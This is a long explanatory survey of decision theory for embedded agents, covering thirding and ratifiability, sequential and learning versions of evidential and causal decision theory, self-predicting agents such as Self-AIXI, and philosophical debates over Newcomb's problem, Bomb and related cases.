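Theodora would behave in exactly this way if she ran three simulations of Dorothea each time and copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6. Dorothea can therefore treat her as doing so. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and by thirding, Dorothea gives herself a 1/7 probability of being real. With these beliefs, her best policy, to cooperate with probability about 0.88, is ratifiable under CDT.

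A fixed number of simulations can't reproduce every dependence. Suppose a dependant cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of cooperating. The dependant then always cooperates when p is 1/2 and never does when p is 0. But an agent with p = 1/2 has some chance of defecting in every simulation, which is also what the dependant sees when p is 0. The dependant would have to defect after seeing this, so it couldn't always cooperate when p is 1/2.

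Cooper and colleagues get around this in two ways. The first approximates the dependence with more and more simulations. The dependant samples the agent's choice many times and applies F to the observed frequencies. In the second, the number of simulations and how they are used vary with the policy the agent expects to follow, so that the simulations reproduce only the effect of small changes to that policy. The agent treats her policy as evidence about which simulations exist but not as a cause of them.

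Their last approach does without simulations. They call it *generalised generalised thirding* (GGT). Thirding weights each place by how often the agent expects to be there. GGT multiplies this by a weight for how strongly the dependant at that place responds to her policy. It also replaces the assumption that the dependant does whatever she does with a rule for how her act changes its behaviour. Formally, for a small step ε from her policy π towards another policy π′, the weight ρ and the rule τ must satisfy

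F(π + ε(π′ − π)) = F(π) + ερ(τ(π′) − F(π)),

up to an error that vanishes faster than ε.

For the predictor that is right 75% of the time, one valid choice is a weight of 1. The agent then gives probability 1/2 to being the forecast and 1/2 to being herself. If she is the forecast, one-boxing raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%. The gain from one-boxing is ½ × 0.5 × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $249,500. In the simulation model, her probability of being simulated was 1/3 and the gain was about $332,667. The two gains have the same sign because each is the difference between the policies' values, $499,000, divided by a positive number, which is 2 for the GGT weights and 1.5 for the simulation model.

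The results for the four approaches, all with CDT, are as follows.

| Approach | What F must be | What Cooper and colleagues prove |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of simulations | a polynomial that needs no negative coefficients when written in the probabilities of all the actions | every best policy is ratifiable |
| Ever more simulations | continuous | some sequence of ratifiable policies for the approximate problems converges to the best policies |
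| Simulations that vary with the policy | differentiable | every best policy is ratifiable |
| GGT | differentiable | every best policy is ratifiable |

A predictor falls outside these conditions if it leaves the box empty whenever it sees any chance of two-boxing, because F is then discontinuous at p = 1. Cooper and colleagues prove that when such discontinuities are possible, no reasonable rule for self-locating beliefs always makes the best policy ratifiable. A reasonable rule here gives some probability to being any exact copy that might exist, treats the agent's act as making it more likely that the copy acts the same way, and gives no probability to being in a situation that never occurs.

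The mathematics shows that suitable beliefs exist, but not that the agent should hold them. If she knows that the predictor is a psychologist with a notebook, she has no ordinary evidence that she might be a line in the notebook. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should identify with things based only on how they behave, so she should treat anything certain to act as she does like an exact copy of herself. That is a substantial claim about what she is. In Soares's job interview, the candidate's manner depends on her policy, so under GGT she would give some probability to being that manner. An agent can also choose among infinitely many sets of weights that all lead to the same ratifiable policies, which makes the weights look more like a method of calculation than beliefs about where she is.

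### Instances that differ and policies that are stable but poor

A simulation may be able to tell that it is one, perhaps because the simulated room has no dust. The real agent then knows that she is real. If the predictor simply uses the simulation's choice as its prediction, CDT still recommends the best policy, which is to take one box when simulated and both boxes when real, and is worth $1,001,000. CDT and the best policy conflict again if the predictor corrects for this difference and predicts what she will do when she knows she is real.

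A harder case is that of twins whose choices match but whose shoes differ in colour, so that each knows which twin she is. If a twin gives probability only to being someone who sees what she sees, then under CDT she will hold the other twin's choice fixed and defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give some probability to being a dependant that sees something different. EDT has trouble here too. Conitzer constructed a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, against followers of EDT in Sleeping Beauty's position. According to the comment on Taylor's post, double halving no longer secures the best policy once choices at different observations depend on one another.

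The results for CDT also require the instances to randomise independently. In another example from Cooper and colleagues, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor simulates her and puts $3 in the box that the simulation does not take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If she and the simulation randomise independently, her best policy is to pick a box by tossing a coin, which gains $0.50 on average.

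Now suppose that the simulation's coin always lands the same way as hers. Any box she takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But if she expects to take neither, she thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3. Under CDT, taking one is then worth $0.50 if she is real and makes no difference if she is simulated, so she takes a box as long as she gives any probability to being real. CDT also recommends taking a box whatever else she expects to do.

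Even where the theorems hold, a ratifiable policy need not be a good one. If the driver's utilities were instead 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second and 2 for driving past both, the best policy would be always to continue, which is worth 2. But a driver who expects always to exit is sure that he is at the first junction. If he continued, he would expect to exit at the second and get 0, so he exits and gets 1. CDT with thirding gives him no reason to change, because he would have to continue at both junctions to do better, and he considers changing his choice at only one.

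Dorothea has three ratifiable policies. Cooperating with probability 0.88 is worth about 2.19 to her, and never cooperating is worth about 2.08. The third, cooperating with probability about 0.36, is worth about 1.68 and is the worst of all her policies. It is ratifiable because the slope of V is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. Taylor therefore describes the best policy as CDT with thirding plus some further method to ensure that the result is the best overall.

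EDT with double halving avoids these failures when there is only one observation, since all the instances change together. It can still fail when there are several. For example, say an agent has two instances, one in a red room and one in a green room. She gets $10 if both press a button, $1 if neither does, and nothing if only one does. If her policy is never to press, then in either room, holding fixed what she would do in the other, pressing loses her $1. She could get the $10 only by changing what she does in both rooms at once.

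## Agents that act repeatedly inside their environment

Most agents act many times and remember what they did. If the world responds only to their acts, they can find a best policy by backward induction. But if something in the world also carries information about the agent, each act both affects what happens next and gives evidence about a fact that held from the start. The agent's later acts may also be evidence of that fact, even before the agent performs them.

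### Three ways to plan ahead

Everitt and colleagues model repeated action with the same hidden state s as in their one-shot case. The state stays fixed and influences both what the agent perceives and how it acts. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. At each step the agent performs an act a and receives a percept e with utility u(e). The history h records both. The agent's beliefs are a probability distribution μ over hidden states and histories, so they include probabilities for its own acts.

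The value of an act is the utility of the next percept plus the value of what follows, averaged over the possible percepts. Suppose the agent will follow policy π until a fixed last step, and write π⁺ for the acts that π prescribes after the present one. EDT then has an *action-evidential* version,

V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)],

and a *policy-evidential* version,

V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, a, π⁺) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

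CDT has only one version:

V(h, a) = Σ_e μ(e | h, do(a)) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)].

Here V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π from the extended history. Under each version, the agent adopts a policy that prescribes the highest-value act at every history.

All three versions treat past acts as evidence about the hidden state s. The causal version does not use the current or later acts as evidence, and gives s the weight μ(s | h). The action-evidential version also uses the act under consideration, and the policy-evidential version uses both that act and the later ones. CDT does not have separate action and policy versions because an agent that intervenes on its later acts learns nothing about s from them, and those acts come too late to affect the next percept.

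Everitt and colleagues argue that their definition of the policy-evidential version would usually rule out an apparent abuse, in which an agent tries to make rain less likely by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains. The definition requires the policy to prescribe the best act at every history, and once it rained, the strange act would usually not be the best one.

### Newcomb's problem with an extra step

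In one of their examples, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. It initially thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, and its choice matches the predictor's forecast 99% of the time. The main policies have the following values under the three versions.

| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| look, then one-box | $500,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
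| look, then two-box | $501,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |
| don't look, one-box | $990,000 | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| don't look, two-box | $11,000 | $11,000 | $501,000 |

An agent that follows sequential CDT takes both boxes and doesn't care whether it looks inside the box first. Agents that follow either version of EDT refuse to look and then take one box. The policy-evidential agent also values looking and one-boxing at $990,000, but it can't carry out that policy, because once it knows what the box contains, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

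Such agents would pay to avoid seeing inside the box, up to $489,000 for the action-evidential agent and up to $979,000 for the policy-evidential agent. The sums differ because the action-evidential agent doesn't count its later two-boxing as evidence about what it will see. It therefore assigns a 50% chance to finding the box full, although by the model's own probabilities only 1% of agents that look and then two-box find it full.

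In another variation, the agent can sign a contract before the predictor makes its forecast. The contract costs $300,000 and makes the agent pay another $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for anyone who signs. Signing and then one-boxing is worth $700,000 under all three versions. Both evidential agents refuse the contract and one-box anyway, which they value at $990,000. The causal agent values refusing at $501,000, so it signs. It then one-boxes because the penalty is larger than the $1,000 it would gain by taking both boxes, and ends up with $290,000 less than the best policy would bring.

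### A case that divides the two versions of EDT

Suppose half of all agents have a parasite that makes them fond of cats. 80% of agents with the parasite pet a kitten when they meet one, compared with 20% of healthy agents. Petting the kitten is worth 1 and the illness is worth −10. The causal agent pets the kitten, but the evidential agents don't, because petting it would be a sign of the parasite.

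Everitt and colleagues add a doctor who removes the parasite for a fee of 4. Before it meets a kitten, the agent must decide whether to go to the doctor. An agent that stays away is certain to meet a kitten if it is healthy and has a 20% chance of meeting one if it is not. A randomly chosen agent loses 4 by going to the doctor and an average of 4.4 by staying away and petting any kitten it meets. Going is therefore the best policy if we assign policies at random, and the causal agent goes.

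The action-evidential agent goes too. If it stayed away, it would have a 40% chance of meeting no kitten, which would mean it was ill. If it met one and didn't pet it, its chance of illness would be 1 in 21. Staying away is therefore worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. The policy-evidential agent values staying away at about −3.5 and stays away. According to Everitt and colleagues, it takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy.

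However, the figure of −3.5 depends on a quirk of the formal model. Every agent in the model acts twice, so an agent that meets no kitten still makes a second, pointless choice between two equally likely acts. The formula also conditions on the agent following π in this choice, which halves the weight of the case where an ill agent meets no kitten. Without the pointless choice, staying away would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor.

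The formula conditions only on acts that occur, while a policy also covers situations that never arise. If an agent meets no kitten, its acts don't show how it would have treated one. If the agent could condition directly on how it would treat a kitten, it would put its chance of having the parasite at 20% and value staying away at −2. The explanation based on what the agent would do fits this calculation better than the published explanation does.

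CDT has its own difficulty because its choices depend on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. The modeller can rewrite any of these models with a single hidden state by treating everything uncertain as chance that operates while the agent acts. This doesn't change the probability of any sequence of acts and percepts, so neither version of EDT changes its choice. But CDT now agrees with the action-evidential version and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question how to decide what belongs in the hidden state.

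### Learning in a world that responds to the policy

All three versions start from a finished model μ. A learning agent has to get its estimates from experience, which depends on the policy it is following at the time.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so they treat the car the same way every day. Careful driving may do better in this experiment, because it prevents enough accidents to make up for the longer journeys. But once many such cars are on the road and people know that they are always careful, other drivers start to cut them off. Journeys then take even longer, and some of the gain in safety disappears. The experiment measured the effect of driving carefully while other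 people's expectations were held fixed.

Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process* to describe such cases. It generalises the Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which the next state and the reward depend on the present state x and the act a. In a Newcomblike decision process they can also depend directly on the policy π, so the transition function is T(x, a, π) and the reward function is R(x, a, x′, π), where x′ is the next state. The policy may randomise, and the next state and reward can then depend on its probabilities as well as on the act it produces.

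A *value-based* learner estimates the future reward from each act in each state. It updates these estimates as it receives rewards, usually picks the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. Let q_π(x, a) be the true expected reward of doing a in state x when the agent's policy is π. A policy π is ratifiable if every act it might take in a state has the highest q_π in that state.

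The main theorem in Bell and colleagues concerns a learner that converges to a policy π. It assumes that the learner comes to pick only the acts with the highest estimated values, and that these estimates become accurate for π. Under these assumptions, π must be ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. If another act were better under π, its estimated value would eventually be higher, and the learner would move away from π. The theorem covers common algorithms such as Q-learning if they keep exploring, use suitable learning rates and face an environment that responds continuously to the policy.

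In their version of Newcomb's problem, a full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box 5. The predictor knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing and fills the opaque box with probability p. Hence

q(one-box) = 10p

q(two-box) = 10p + 5

V(p) = p · 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The best policy is to always one-box (p = 1), which is worth 10. It isn't ratifiable, because two-boxing occasionally under that policy would bring 15 each time. The only ratifiable policy is to always two-box (p = 0), which is worth 5, less than any other policy. A learner that starts out one-boxing will occasionally try two-boxing, see that it gets more from it, and do it more often, so the box will be full less often. Once the learner always two-boxes, it has no reason to go back, because the box is then always empty and trying one-boxing brings nothing.

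This result holds only if the predictor knows the policy but can't foresee the random draw. If the predictor instead forecasts each act with fixed accuracy, including the exploratory ones, the expected reward depends only on the act. The problem is then an ordinary Markov decision process, and the learner comes to one-box. So the same learning algorithm can make EDT's choice with one predictor and CDT's with another. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows only the probabilities is more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's source code may be able to work out the probabilities of its acts but not the acts themselves.

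A learner that stops exploring can settle on more policies. It never finds out about acts it doesn't take, so the theorem requires only that the acts it does take be equally good. Any policy that always takes the same act in a given state meets this requirement, including one-boxing. Such a learner could keep one-boxing, the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but only because it no longer tries two-boxing, which would lead it to switch.

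When the environment responds continuously to the policy, some ratifiable policy always exists, but the learner may not reach one. In Death in Damascus, Death goes to whichever of two cities he predicts the agent will be in. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose a city by tossing a fair coin. A learner that always favours the act with the highest estimated value, apart from rare experiments, never mixes evenly and so never settles. A learner whose choice probabilities change gradually with its estimates can settle. In a version with unequal payoffs, Bell and colleagues found that such a learner reliably reached the best policy when they reduced its randomness slowly enough. They also built a problem with three acts in which even a gradual learner almost surely fails to settle.

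The paper suggests estimating the value of whole policies instead of single acts, but leaves open how practical this would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the convergence theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It implements an agent for simple problems with a single state, including Newcomb-like ones. The agent plans using a lower expectation, which is the worst expected result among the probability distributions it considers.

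### Agents that predict their own acts

Unlike value-based learners, the embedded Bayesian agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe have an explicit model of themselves. Their hypotheses are *universes*, each of which assigns probabilities to the agent's own acts as well as to its percepts. Averaging these probabilities over the universes gives the agent a self-model, ρ(a | h), and an environment model, ρ(e | h, a).

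The agent learns from what it does in the same way as from what it perceives. If w(λ | h) is its probability for universe λ, then performing a changes that probability to

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h).

Conditioning on an action *a* increases the weight of universes in which the agent was likely to take it. This can change what the agent expects of everything else in those universes, including other agents.

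In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation is worth 2, mutual defection 1, and defecting against a cooperator 3. Suppose the agent gives probability c to universes in which the other player always makes the same choice as it does, and 1 − c to universes in which the other player tosses a fair coin, and considers its own cooperation and defection equally likely in both kinds. If it cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability (1 + c)/2, so cooperation is worth 1 + c. Defection is worth 2 − c, so the agent cooperates when c is above one half. An agent that didn't treat its own act as evidence would expect the other player to cooperate half the time whatever it did, and would defect.

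The agent's rule is thus the action-evidential version of EDT. Meulemans and colleagues chose it over CDT partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. They also note that it is closer to how current foundation models work. These models are trained to predict sequences of data, so they estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The paper leaves out the policy-evidential version and functional decision theory because they are hard to formalise for agents that act repeatedly and have little connection with current prediction models. These reasons of convenience don't show that the action-evidential version makes better choices. An agent that uses it still conditions on its history, so it would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging if Omega's coin had landed heads, however accurate its predictions had become.

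Those predictions do become accurate under a demanding condition called the *grain of truth*, which requires the agent to give positive probability to the universe it inhabits. That universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on the probabilities it started with, so changing those probabilities to include the universe may change the universe itself. Meulemans and colleagues get around this circularity with mathematical devices such as *reflective oracles*, which answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. When the condition holds, the agent's predictions of the world and of itself converge to the truth along the history it lives through. This convergence does not cover what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

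### An agent that doubts its later self

An agent with a self-model can save effort by comparing only the acts available now and assuming that it will later behave as the model predicts, instead of planning its whole future. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) favours such one-step planning because this approach doesn't assume that the agent controls its future acts.

He illustrates the advantage with a robot cleaning up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. A robot that plans all its later acts assumes it will carry them out, so it keeps returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. If it predicts its later acts instead, it can learn to stay out.

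The disadvantage appears in an example called "sink or swim". An agent wants to get from one island to another and is an excellent swimmer. It only has to jump in and swim, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose that arriving is worth 10, drowning −1,000 and staying put 0. If q is the agent's probability that it will swim once it has jumped, jumping is worth

10q − 1,000(1 − q) = 1,010q − 1,000.

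The expected value of jumping is positive only if q is above about 99.01%. An agent that is 95% sure that it would swim values jumping at −40.5 and stays where it is, although the policy of jumping and then swimming is worth 10. The agent would in fact swim if it were in the water, but it never learns this because it never jumps.

Nobody predicts or copies the agent here, and the environment responds only to its actions. Backward induction would assign the decision in the water the value of its best option, swimming. The agent instead averages over the values of the acts it thinks it might take. CDT gives the same result as EDT if they use the same q, because whatever happens in the water is an effect of jumping. An agent that chooses one act at a time must therefore also expect to choose well later in order to carry out the best policy.

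The trouble here is that the agent's model of itself fails to reflect its policy. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model does reflect the agent's policy, but CDT ignores the connection. An agent outside its environment could have the same doubts about itself, but an embedded agent has more reason for them because radiation can damage only a physical machine. If the agent really would sink one time in twenty, staying put would be the right choice, because the agent could not reliably carry out the policy of jumping and then swimming.

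Planning two steps ahead solves this case, because the agent then chooses what to do in the water. Meulemans and colleagues define planners that look ahead any fixed number of steps. But a planner that chooses its later acts also assumes that it will perform them, which is the assumption that misled the robot.

### Whether self-trust is enough

A one-step planner might come to trust itself as it gains experience. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) studies one such planner, Self-AIXI, which keeps separate beliefs about its policy and its environment. The paper proves that Self-AIXI's performance approaches that of AIXI, the ideal planner, if Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that no act leads to situations in which the agent falls much further short of the optimum than it usually does. The paper conjectures that this condition holds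 except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the island example, it amounts to the agent knowing that it would swim if it jumped, although it has never jumped.

Wyeth proposed a more transparent condition, self-trust. His theorem states that an agent in a deterministic environment is nearly optimal if it is confident enough that it is in that environment and that it will keep choosing by its own one-step rule. He has since marked the theorem as broken. He overlooked in the proof that the agent may underestimate the value of acts it doesn't take, and he doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

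The island example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent's rule is to stay put, but to swim if it is ever in the water. The agent is 99.9% sure that it will follow this rule, and gives the remaining 0.1% to the hypothesis that it acts at random. An evidential agent evaluates jumping by conditioning on having jumped. An agent following the rule would never jump, so the evidential agent becomes certain that it acts at random. Swimming then has a probability of one half, and jumping is worth −495. The agent therefore stays put, as its rule says. Raising its initial confidence in following the rule to 99.9999% would change nothing, because conditioning on the jump would still rule out that hypothesis.

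A causal agent with the same beliefs would keep its 99.9% confidence when it considered jumping. It would expect to swim with probability 99.95%, value jumping at about 9.5, and jump. The agent's choice therefore depends on whether it updates its self-model on the act it is considering. Wyeth notes that the Self-AIXI paper is inconsistent on this point. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) points out that one definition of the action values would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist.

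Wyeth suggests that a specially chosen "cooperative" reflective oracle might repair his theorem, but nobody seems to have published a repair. The closest result is for Self-AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) makes that agent occasionally act at random, and argues that it then becomes nearly optimal in the long run without the condition that Wyeth criticised. Random acts let an agent see what happens when it departs from its usual behaviour. They help less on the island, where a single mistake is fatal. An agent that chose at random between swimming and sinking 2% of the time would drown in 1% of its attempts, and jumping would then be worth −0.1.

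## Whether rejecting the policy's choice is a mistake

Before Omega tosses its coin, a policy of paying is worth $45 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin lands heads, an agent who refuses keeps $10 that she would otherwise lose. Nobody disputes these figures, but people disagree about whether she was wrong to refuse because paying was the better policy before the toss.

### Acts and policies as separate questions

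One answer is that rejecting the best policy's choice need not be a mistake, because V(π) rates policies and the agent is choosing an act. MacAskill gives a version of this answer in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He borrows the term *evaluative focal point* from moral philosophy for whatever a theory evaluates, which may be an act, a motive, a character or a set of rules. A theory can evaluate one of these directly and another indirectly. Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, evaluates sets of rules by their consequences but evaluates acts by whether they conform to the best rules. On that view, the right act need not have the best consequences.

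MacAskill also separates the standard for success from the method for achieving it. A chess player wins by checkmating her opponent, but she would play badly if she thought only about checkmate. She does better by following rules of thumb, such as keeping her queen back early in the game.

He thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares blur these distinctions when they claim that functional decision theory gets the most utility. The claim could be about acts, about people who follow the theory, or about the outputs of decision procedures. In transparent Newcomb, being disposed to leave the small box is worth $979,010 more than being disposed to take both. Yet whenever the agent acts on that disposition, she ends up $1,000 poorer than if she had taken the small box too. If which disposition is best and which act is best are separate questions, EDT and CDT can be right about the act even though neither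 produces the best policy.

Wyeth divides the subject in a similar way. *Action theory* is about which act is best for an agent modeled as separate from the world. *Policy theory* is about which policy is best when the environment may be able to read it. *Agent theory* is about what it would be best to build, so it also covers the physical machine and its limits. If a flood is coming, for example, the best thing to build may be a boat. Wyeth places CDT in action theory and sometimes places EDT in policy theory, so he thinks it makes little sense to argue over which is better in general. He would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if he knew he wasn't a simulation, but if he were designing an agent for a world full of Omegas, he would build it to take one.

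On this view, someone can accept CDT as the account of rational action and still decline to build AI systems that follow it. Demski thinks this settles the disagreement too easily. If an agent who follows EDT or CDT could choose a decision procedure for later problems of this kind, she would often choose a different one by her own theory's standard, whereas an agent who chose by policies would keep the one she had. Demski wants the best procedure to carry out the best policy, and the best policy to consist of the best acts. MacAskill and Wyeth reject the assumption that the best procedure, policy and acts must agree in this way.

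### What the agent already knows

The simplest defence of two-boxing is that the money is already in the box or it isn't. Drescher illustrates this by imagining a friend who can see inside the opaque box and wants the agent to end up as rich as possible. Whatever the friend sees, she will advise taking both boxes. The agent already knows what the friend would say, so it seems odd to ignore the advice just because nobody has given it.

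Two-boxers still tend to leave with less money. David Lewis's explanation was that the predictor rewards irrationality. Two-boxers usually choose between $1,000 and nothing and take the $1,000, while one-boxers usually choose between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000 and take the smaller sum. In Joyce's version, the woman who accepts the $1,000 note says she isn't rich because the psychologist never thought she was the kind of person who would refuse it. She may envy people who refuse, but she doesn't conclude that she should have refused on Monday.

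On this defence, whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent believes and wants when she makes it. Her earlier plans matter only through their effects on those beliefs and desires. Brian Hedden has defended a general view of this kind, called time-slice rationality. Suppose Omega asks an agent for $10, and she remembers that she would have liked to commit herself to paying. For a time-slice theorist, what she remembers is a fact about her past and gives her no reason to pay.

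MacAskill turns the idea into a principle, *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which someone who is certain about the state of the world and about what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest utility. Following the best policy violates this principle in transparent Newcomb and in counterfactual mugging. MacAskill designed the example "Bomb" to make violating it look as bad as possible.

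In Bomb, the last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in the left box only if a simulation showed that she would take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. It left a note saying that it expected her to take the right box and so put the bomb in the left one.

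Someone who would take the left box on reading such a note almost never finds a bomb and so almost always pays nothing, while someone who would take the right box almost always pays $100. If the predictor's failure rate is 1 in 10²⁴, going left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶. EDT and CDT both recommend paying the $100. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left box despite the bomb, which MacAskill considers far less plausible than the worst advice EDT or CDT gives.

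Demski replied that an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took excellent odds, lost, and then called the bet irrational. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because the gambler has already staked his money, while the person reading the note can still pay $100 and live. A defender of the policy has to say that this difference doesn't matter, because the odds were excellent only for people who would go left even after reading the note. She must therefore reject Guaranteed Payoffs, at least when certainty comes from an observation whose probability depended on the agent's policy.

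### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The usual argument for one-boxing takes its name from the title of a 1981 paper by Lewis, "Why Ain'cha Rich?". Arif Ahmed and Huw Price spelled out its steps, and Isaacs and Levinstein apply the same steps to a case of their own. In Newcomb's problem, the argument runs:

1. The average return from one-boxing is higher than the average return from two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
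3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT recommends an option that is foreseeably worse.

The causal decision theorist can accept that one-boxers get more money on average but object to comparing them with two-boxers as a whole. Among people whose opaque box is full, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more than those who take one, and the same is true among people whose opaque box is empty. If the predictor is 99% accurate, two-boxers still average $979,000 less overall, because most of them have an empty opaque box. On the causal view, as Isaacs and Levinstein describe it, one-boxers tend to walk into better rooms, but what they do there isn't what makes them richer.

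Drescher also has a thought experiment for the other side. The agent plays the game repeatedly with toy money before playing for real. She tries feints and sudden changes of mind, but the opaque box is full every time she takes it alone and empty every time she takes both. By the time she plays for real, she is used to getting $1,000,000 when she takes one box and $1,000 when she takes both. A two-boxer can still point out that she left $1,000 behind in every practice round in which she took one box. Practice makes the average payoffs vivid to her, but she never sees what happens when she departs from the forecast.

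The argument from riches needs a further step to support the best policy in transparent Newcomb. Among people who see a full box, those who take both boxes are richer. Leaving the small box pays better only if the comparison includes everyone who enters the room, whatever they see. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical blog post, attributes this broader standard to Yudkowsky and Soares, who judge how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. Someone can accept the argument for single acts, as many followers of EDT do, without accepting it for patterns of behaviour.

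Followers of EDT also face a case in which the argument counts against them. In Isaacs and Levinstein's "Torture", kidnappers toss a fair coin in private. They will release John unharmed if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. First he goes through two rounds, and in each one a light flashes either red or green. The chance of red is 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash is red. The kidnappers wipe his memory between the rounds. John is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he is looking at a red light now.

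If he refuses to pay, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he pays, he may be in the second round with a lamp that he has already rigged, where the light is weaker evidence, so with thirding his chance of torture is about 87%. EDT recommends paying $1 for this lower chance if he cares enough about avoiding torture. But the kidnappers torture half of those who pay and half of those who refuse. Paying costs an average of $1.09 and changes only how often people see red.

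If John used double halving, he would keep his money. Double halving gives him an 84% chance of torture whether he pays or not, because he learns only that he sees red at least once. Isaacs and Levinstein remove this result by adding a second coin, which makes one flash bright and the other dim. No observation can then occur twice, so the main rules for self-locating belief all give him an 87% chance of torture if he pays and 90% if he refuses.

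They compare John to someone with migraines who gets a warning from a company the day before each attack. She could pay the company to send false warnings as well, which would make each warning less alarming, but she would have just as many headaches. EDT doesn't recommend buying the false warnings, but it does count learning that she bought them in the past as good news. In John's case, paying now is evidence that he paid before.

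CDT recommends that John keep his money, so anyone who defends one-boxing because of its average winnings should agree with CDT here. If we judge by average results, neither theory does best in both problems, but the policy with the highest V(π) does best in each.

### What each side counts as a fair test

Causal decision theorists think it is fair to compare two players' winnings only if both had the same opportunities, which means the opaque box must have the same contents for each. Ian Wells used this idea against EDT, in a case with several choices and coin tosses where a follower of EDT is certain to end up poorer than a follower of CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein object that the two players have different beliefs about what they themselves will do, so they aren't facing the same decision problem.

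People who judge by policies want a different sort of equality, in which the predictor can treat players differently as long as its treatment depends only on what each player would do. A prize for anyone who has never heard of CDT would be unfair, because two people with the same policy could get different amounts. Newcomb's predictor is fair by this standard, because it gives the same amount to someone who one-boxes out of superstition as to someone who does so after a long calculation.

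MacAskill thinks that doing best on "fair" problems is a weak argument for functional decision theory if its defenders can't define that class or explain why it is interesting. One way to define a fair problem is as one that can be written as a program that calls π without reading its code. Demski also suggests using single-player game trees, which can't express a reward for holding a particular theory.

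This definition of a fair problem doesn't explain why performance on fair problems matters. Wyeth finds it far-fetched that an environment would have access to an agent's policy but not to the program that implements it. Someone who can inspect an AI system's code to predict its choices could just as easily reward it for the way it reasons. If such rewards are common, doing best on fair problems does not guarantee doing well overall.

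Each standard of fairness also favours its proposers' own theory, since CDT holds the contents of the box fixed and V(π) lets them vary with the policy. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that any sensible decision theory will be optimal by its own idea of optimality, and conclude that the best objection to a theory makes that idea look foolish. Bomb is meant as such an objection to functional decision theory, and Torture as one to EDT.

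### Regret and the wish to be bound

Both one-boxers and two-boxers can appeal to regret. Someone who takes only a full opaque box knows that she could have had another $1,000, and she knew before she chose that she would think so. Someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty has no such regret about her act, since taking only the opaque box would have left her with nothing. Regret about acts therefore supports two-boxing. But she may still wish that she had been the kind of person for whom the predictor fills the box, and this regret about her disposition supports one-boxing.

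The agent's wish to bind herself is a harder problem for CDT. Before the forecast, an agent who follows CDT would pay up to $979,000 for a device that forced her to take one box. Under CDT, she should spend most of the prize to stop herself from following CDT later. An agent who could carry out the policy without being forced would not need the device.

EDT has the same problem when its followers pay not to see inside the box. Isaacs and Levinstein think this is less embarrassing than John paying his dollar. The agent who pays to stay ignorant at least gets her later self to choose better, while John gets only less alarming news.

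The philosopher David Gauthier argued in the 1980s that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. He was mainly interested in cooperation. People who are disposed to keep agreements with others like themselves get offers that opportunists don't, and Gauthier held that they act rationally when they keep their word, even if breaking it would benefit them more. Parfit disagreed. He imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but it doesn't follow that what he does under its influence is rational too.

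According to Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, as Isaacs and Levinstein summarize it, an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life, before anyone had made predictions about her. She takes one box because she would have wanted to bind herself to that choice, not because learning that she takes one box would be good news.

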